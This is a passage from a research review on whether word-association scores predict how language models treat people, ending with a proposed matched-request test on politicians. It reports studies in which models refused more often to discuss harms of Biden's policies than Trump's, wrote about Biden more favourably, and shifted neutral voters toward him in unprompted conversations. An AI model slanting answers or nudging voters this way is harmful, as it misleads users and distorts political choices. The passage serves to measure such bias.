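Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, tried to predict a model's answers from its probabilities. Their measure starts with a nearly empty prompt, "These words are associated: Adams and", and takes the probability of each trait word as the next word. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 across the list. Here is an invented example:

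| | honest | capable | corrupt | weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the prompt | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rescaled | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The average for the good words minus the average for the bad ones is 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25.

The researchers calculated such scores for 399 mostly non-social words in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and had the model rate how pleasant each word was. The scores and ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73. For two non-chat models, the scores also predicted how the model would classify phrases from film reviews. The paper presents this as the first strong link between this type of measure and the text a generative model produces.

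The same scores, however, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with ratings by people. Nearly everyone, and nearly every model, rates "love" above "hate", so two measures can agree well because both reflect the common meaning of the words. A correlation across 399 words doesn't show whether a score predicts where a model departs from the common view, which is the harder and more relevant question. For example, it doesn't show whether a model that scores Adams unusually low for someone of that reputation also writes about Adams unusually harshly.

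The behaviour was also similar to the test. Rating the pleasantness of a word is another way of asking for an association, and is very different from making a hiring decision.

### Evidence that they don't

A well-known mismatch between test scores and decisions appears in hiring. In *Bias transmission in large language models*, Morehouse and colleagues (2024, cited by Lehr and colleagues) found that GPT-4 strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in the forced pairing task but didn't systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs. A likely reason is that a model can do the pairing task by reproducing the fact that most mechanics are men, but can choose candidates by judging their qualifications. Training on human feedback may also have made it careful about hiring in particular.

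Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested whether word associations predict decisions in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" and "other-interest". It then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, such as deciding whether a friend with $100 should keep or donate it. Scores on the sorting task did not significantly predict the choices (r = 0.22, p = 0.29).

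The null result doesn't rule out a moderately strong link between word scores and choices, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.57. The word scores also varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. They averaged 0.87 out of 1, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9, probably because any competent model has learned that "generous" means caring about others. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.99 but chose the generous option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and chose it 85% of the time.

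Scores for politicians could hit the same ceiling. If every model assigns "corrupt" to a convicted minister and "honest" to a respected judge, the scores can't predict which model will treat the minister unfairly. Pairs on which models disagree would be more informative.

These studies suggest that scores predict behaviour best when the behaviour closely resembles the test and the test allows for variation. None of them used named public figures, so it is mostly unknown how well association probes predict models' behaviour towards politicians and company chiefs.

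### Matched requests about Biden and Trump

Because the link is so uncertain, it may be better to measure ordinary answers directly. A matched-request test does this by sending the same request about two opposing politicians and comparing the answers. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on 18 models from 2023 and 2024. On each of 45 political topics, they asked what Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's policies were, what good they did and what harm they did. They asked each question ten times, which produced 48,600 answers.

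| Measure and question | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals: what the policies are | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Refusals: positive effects | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Refusals: negative effects | 35.6% | 16.9% |
| Length: positive effects | 170 words | 147 words |
| Length: negative effects | 144 words | 165 words |
| Sentiment: what the policies are | 0.300 | 0.117 |
| Sentiment: positive effects | 0.375 | 0.235 |
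| Sentiment: negative effects | −0.046 | −0.120 |

Every row favours Biden, but some are better evidence than others. The sentiment tool adds up scores from a dictionary of positive and negative words. A neutral summary of a policy on deportations or crime will contain more negative words than one on childcare grants, whoever proposed it, so part of the sentiment gap could come from the policies themselves. Refusals tend to be short, so the length gap may partly reflect the refusal gap.

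The refusals are the hardest to excuse, because almost any policy has drawbacks, and a model that can describe those of one candidate's policies should usually be able to do the same for the other's. The researchers noticed that their refusal detector was more likely to flag answers about Trump, so they replaced both candidates' names with letters before running it.

The same study also asked each model which candidate it would vote for, a direct question that works like an association probe. Sixteen of the 18 models chose Biden in all 100 runs, so the votes again varied too little between models to be much use for prediction. Models with identical votes differed in how far their answers leaned, and the Claude models had some of the largest gaps.

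Comparing three models before and after instruction tuning gives a little more evidence on whether sentiment scores predict votes. The average sentiment gap on neutral questions rose from 0.127 in the base models to 0.184 in the tuned ones. Votes for Biden also rose, from 47 to 100 for Mixtral and from 85 to 100 for Llama 3, and stayed at 100 for Qwen. However, three models are too few to show that one measure predicts the other.

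Ordinary answers can also affect voters' preferences. Potter and colleagues had US registered voters discuss the candidates' policies over five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, none of which were instructed to persuade anyone. Afterwards, Biden's lead among the participants had grown from 0.7% to 4.6%, and 24% of those who had been neutral leaned towards him. The researchers say they can't identify which features of the conversations caused the shift, though among neutral voters it correlated with how far the answers leaned towards Biden. They also note that such effects often fade, and that persuasion tends to work less well close to an election.

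### A direct test for politicians

A matched-request test can supply the outcome that studies of association probes lack. A researcher could take 100 politicians, measure each one's association score, and then send the same requests about all of them: summarise this person's career, list the main criticisms, draft a speech in their support. The analysis would be:

slant of the answers = a + b × association score + c × evidence about the person's conduct

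The last term is essential because politicians with worse records could get both lower scores and harsher summaries. The two would then correlate even if the score contained nothing beyond the public record. If b stays clearly above zero with the record in the equation, the score adds information about how the model will treat someone.

The researcher should run this separately in each setting that matters, such as the API without a system prompt and the public website, because b may differ between them.
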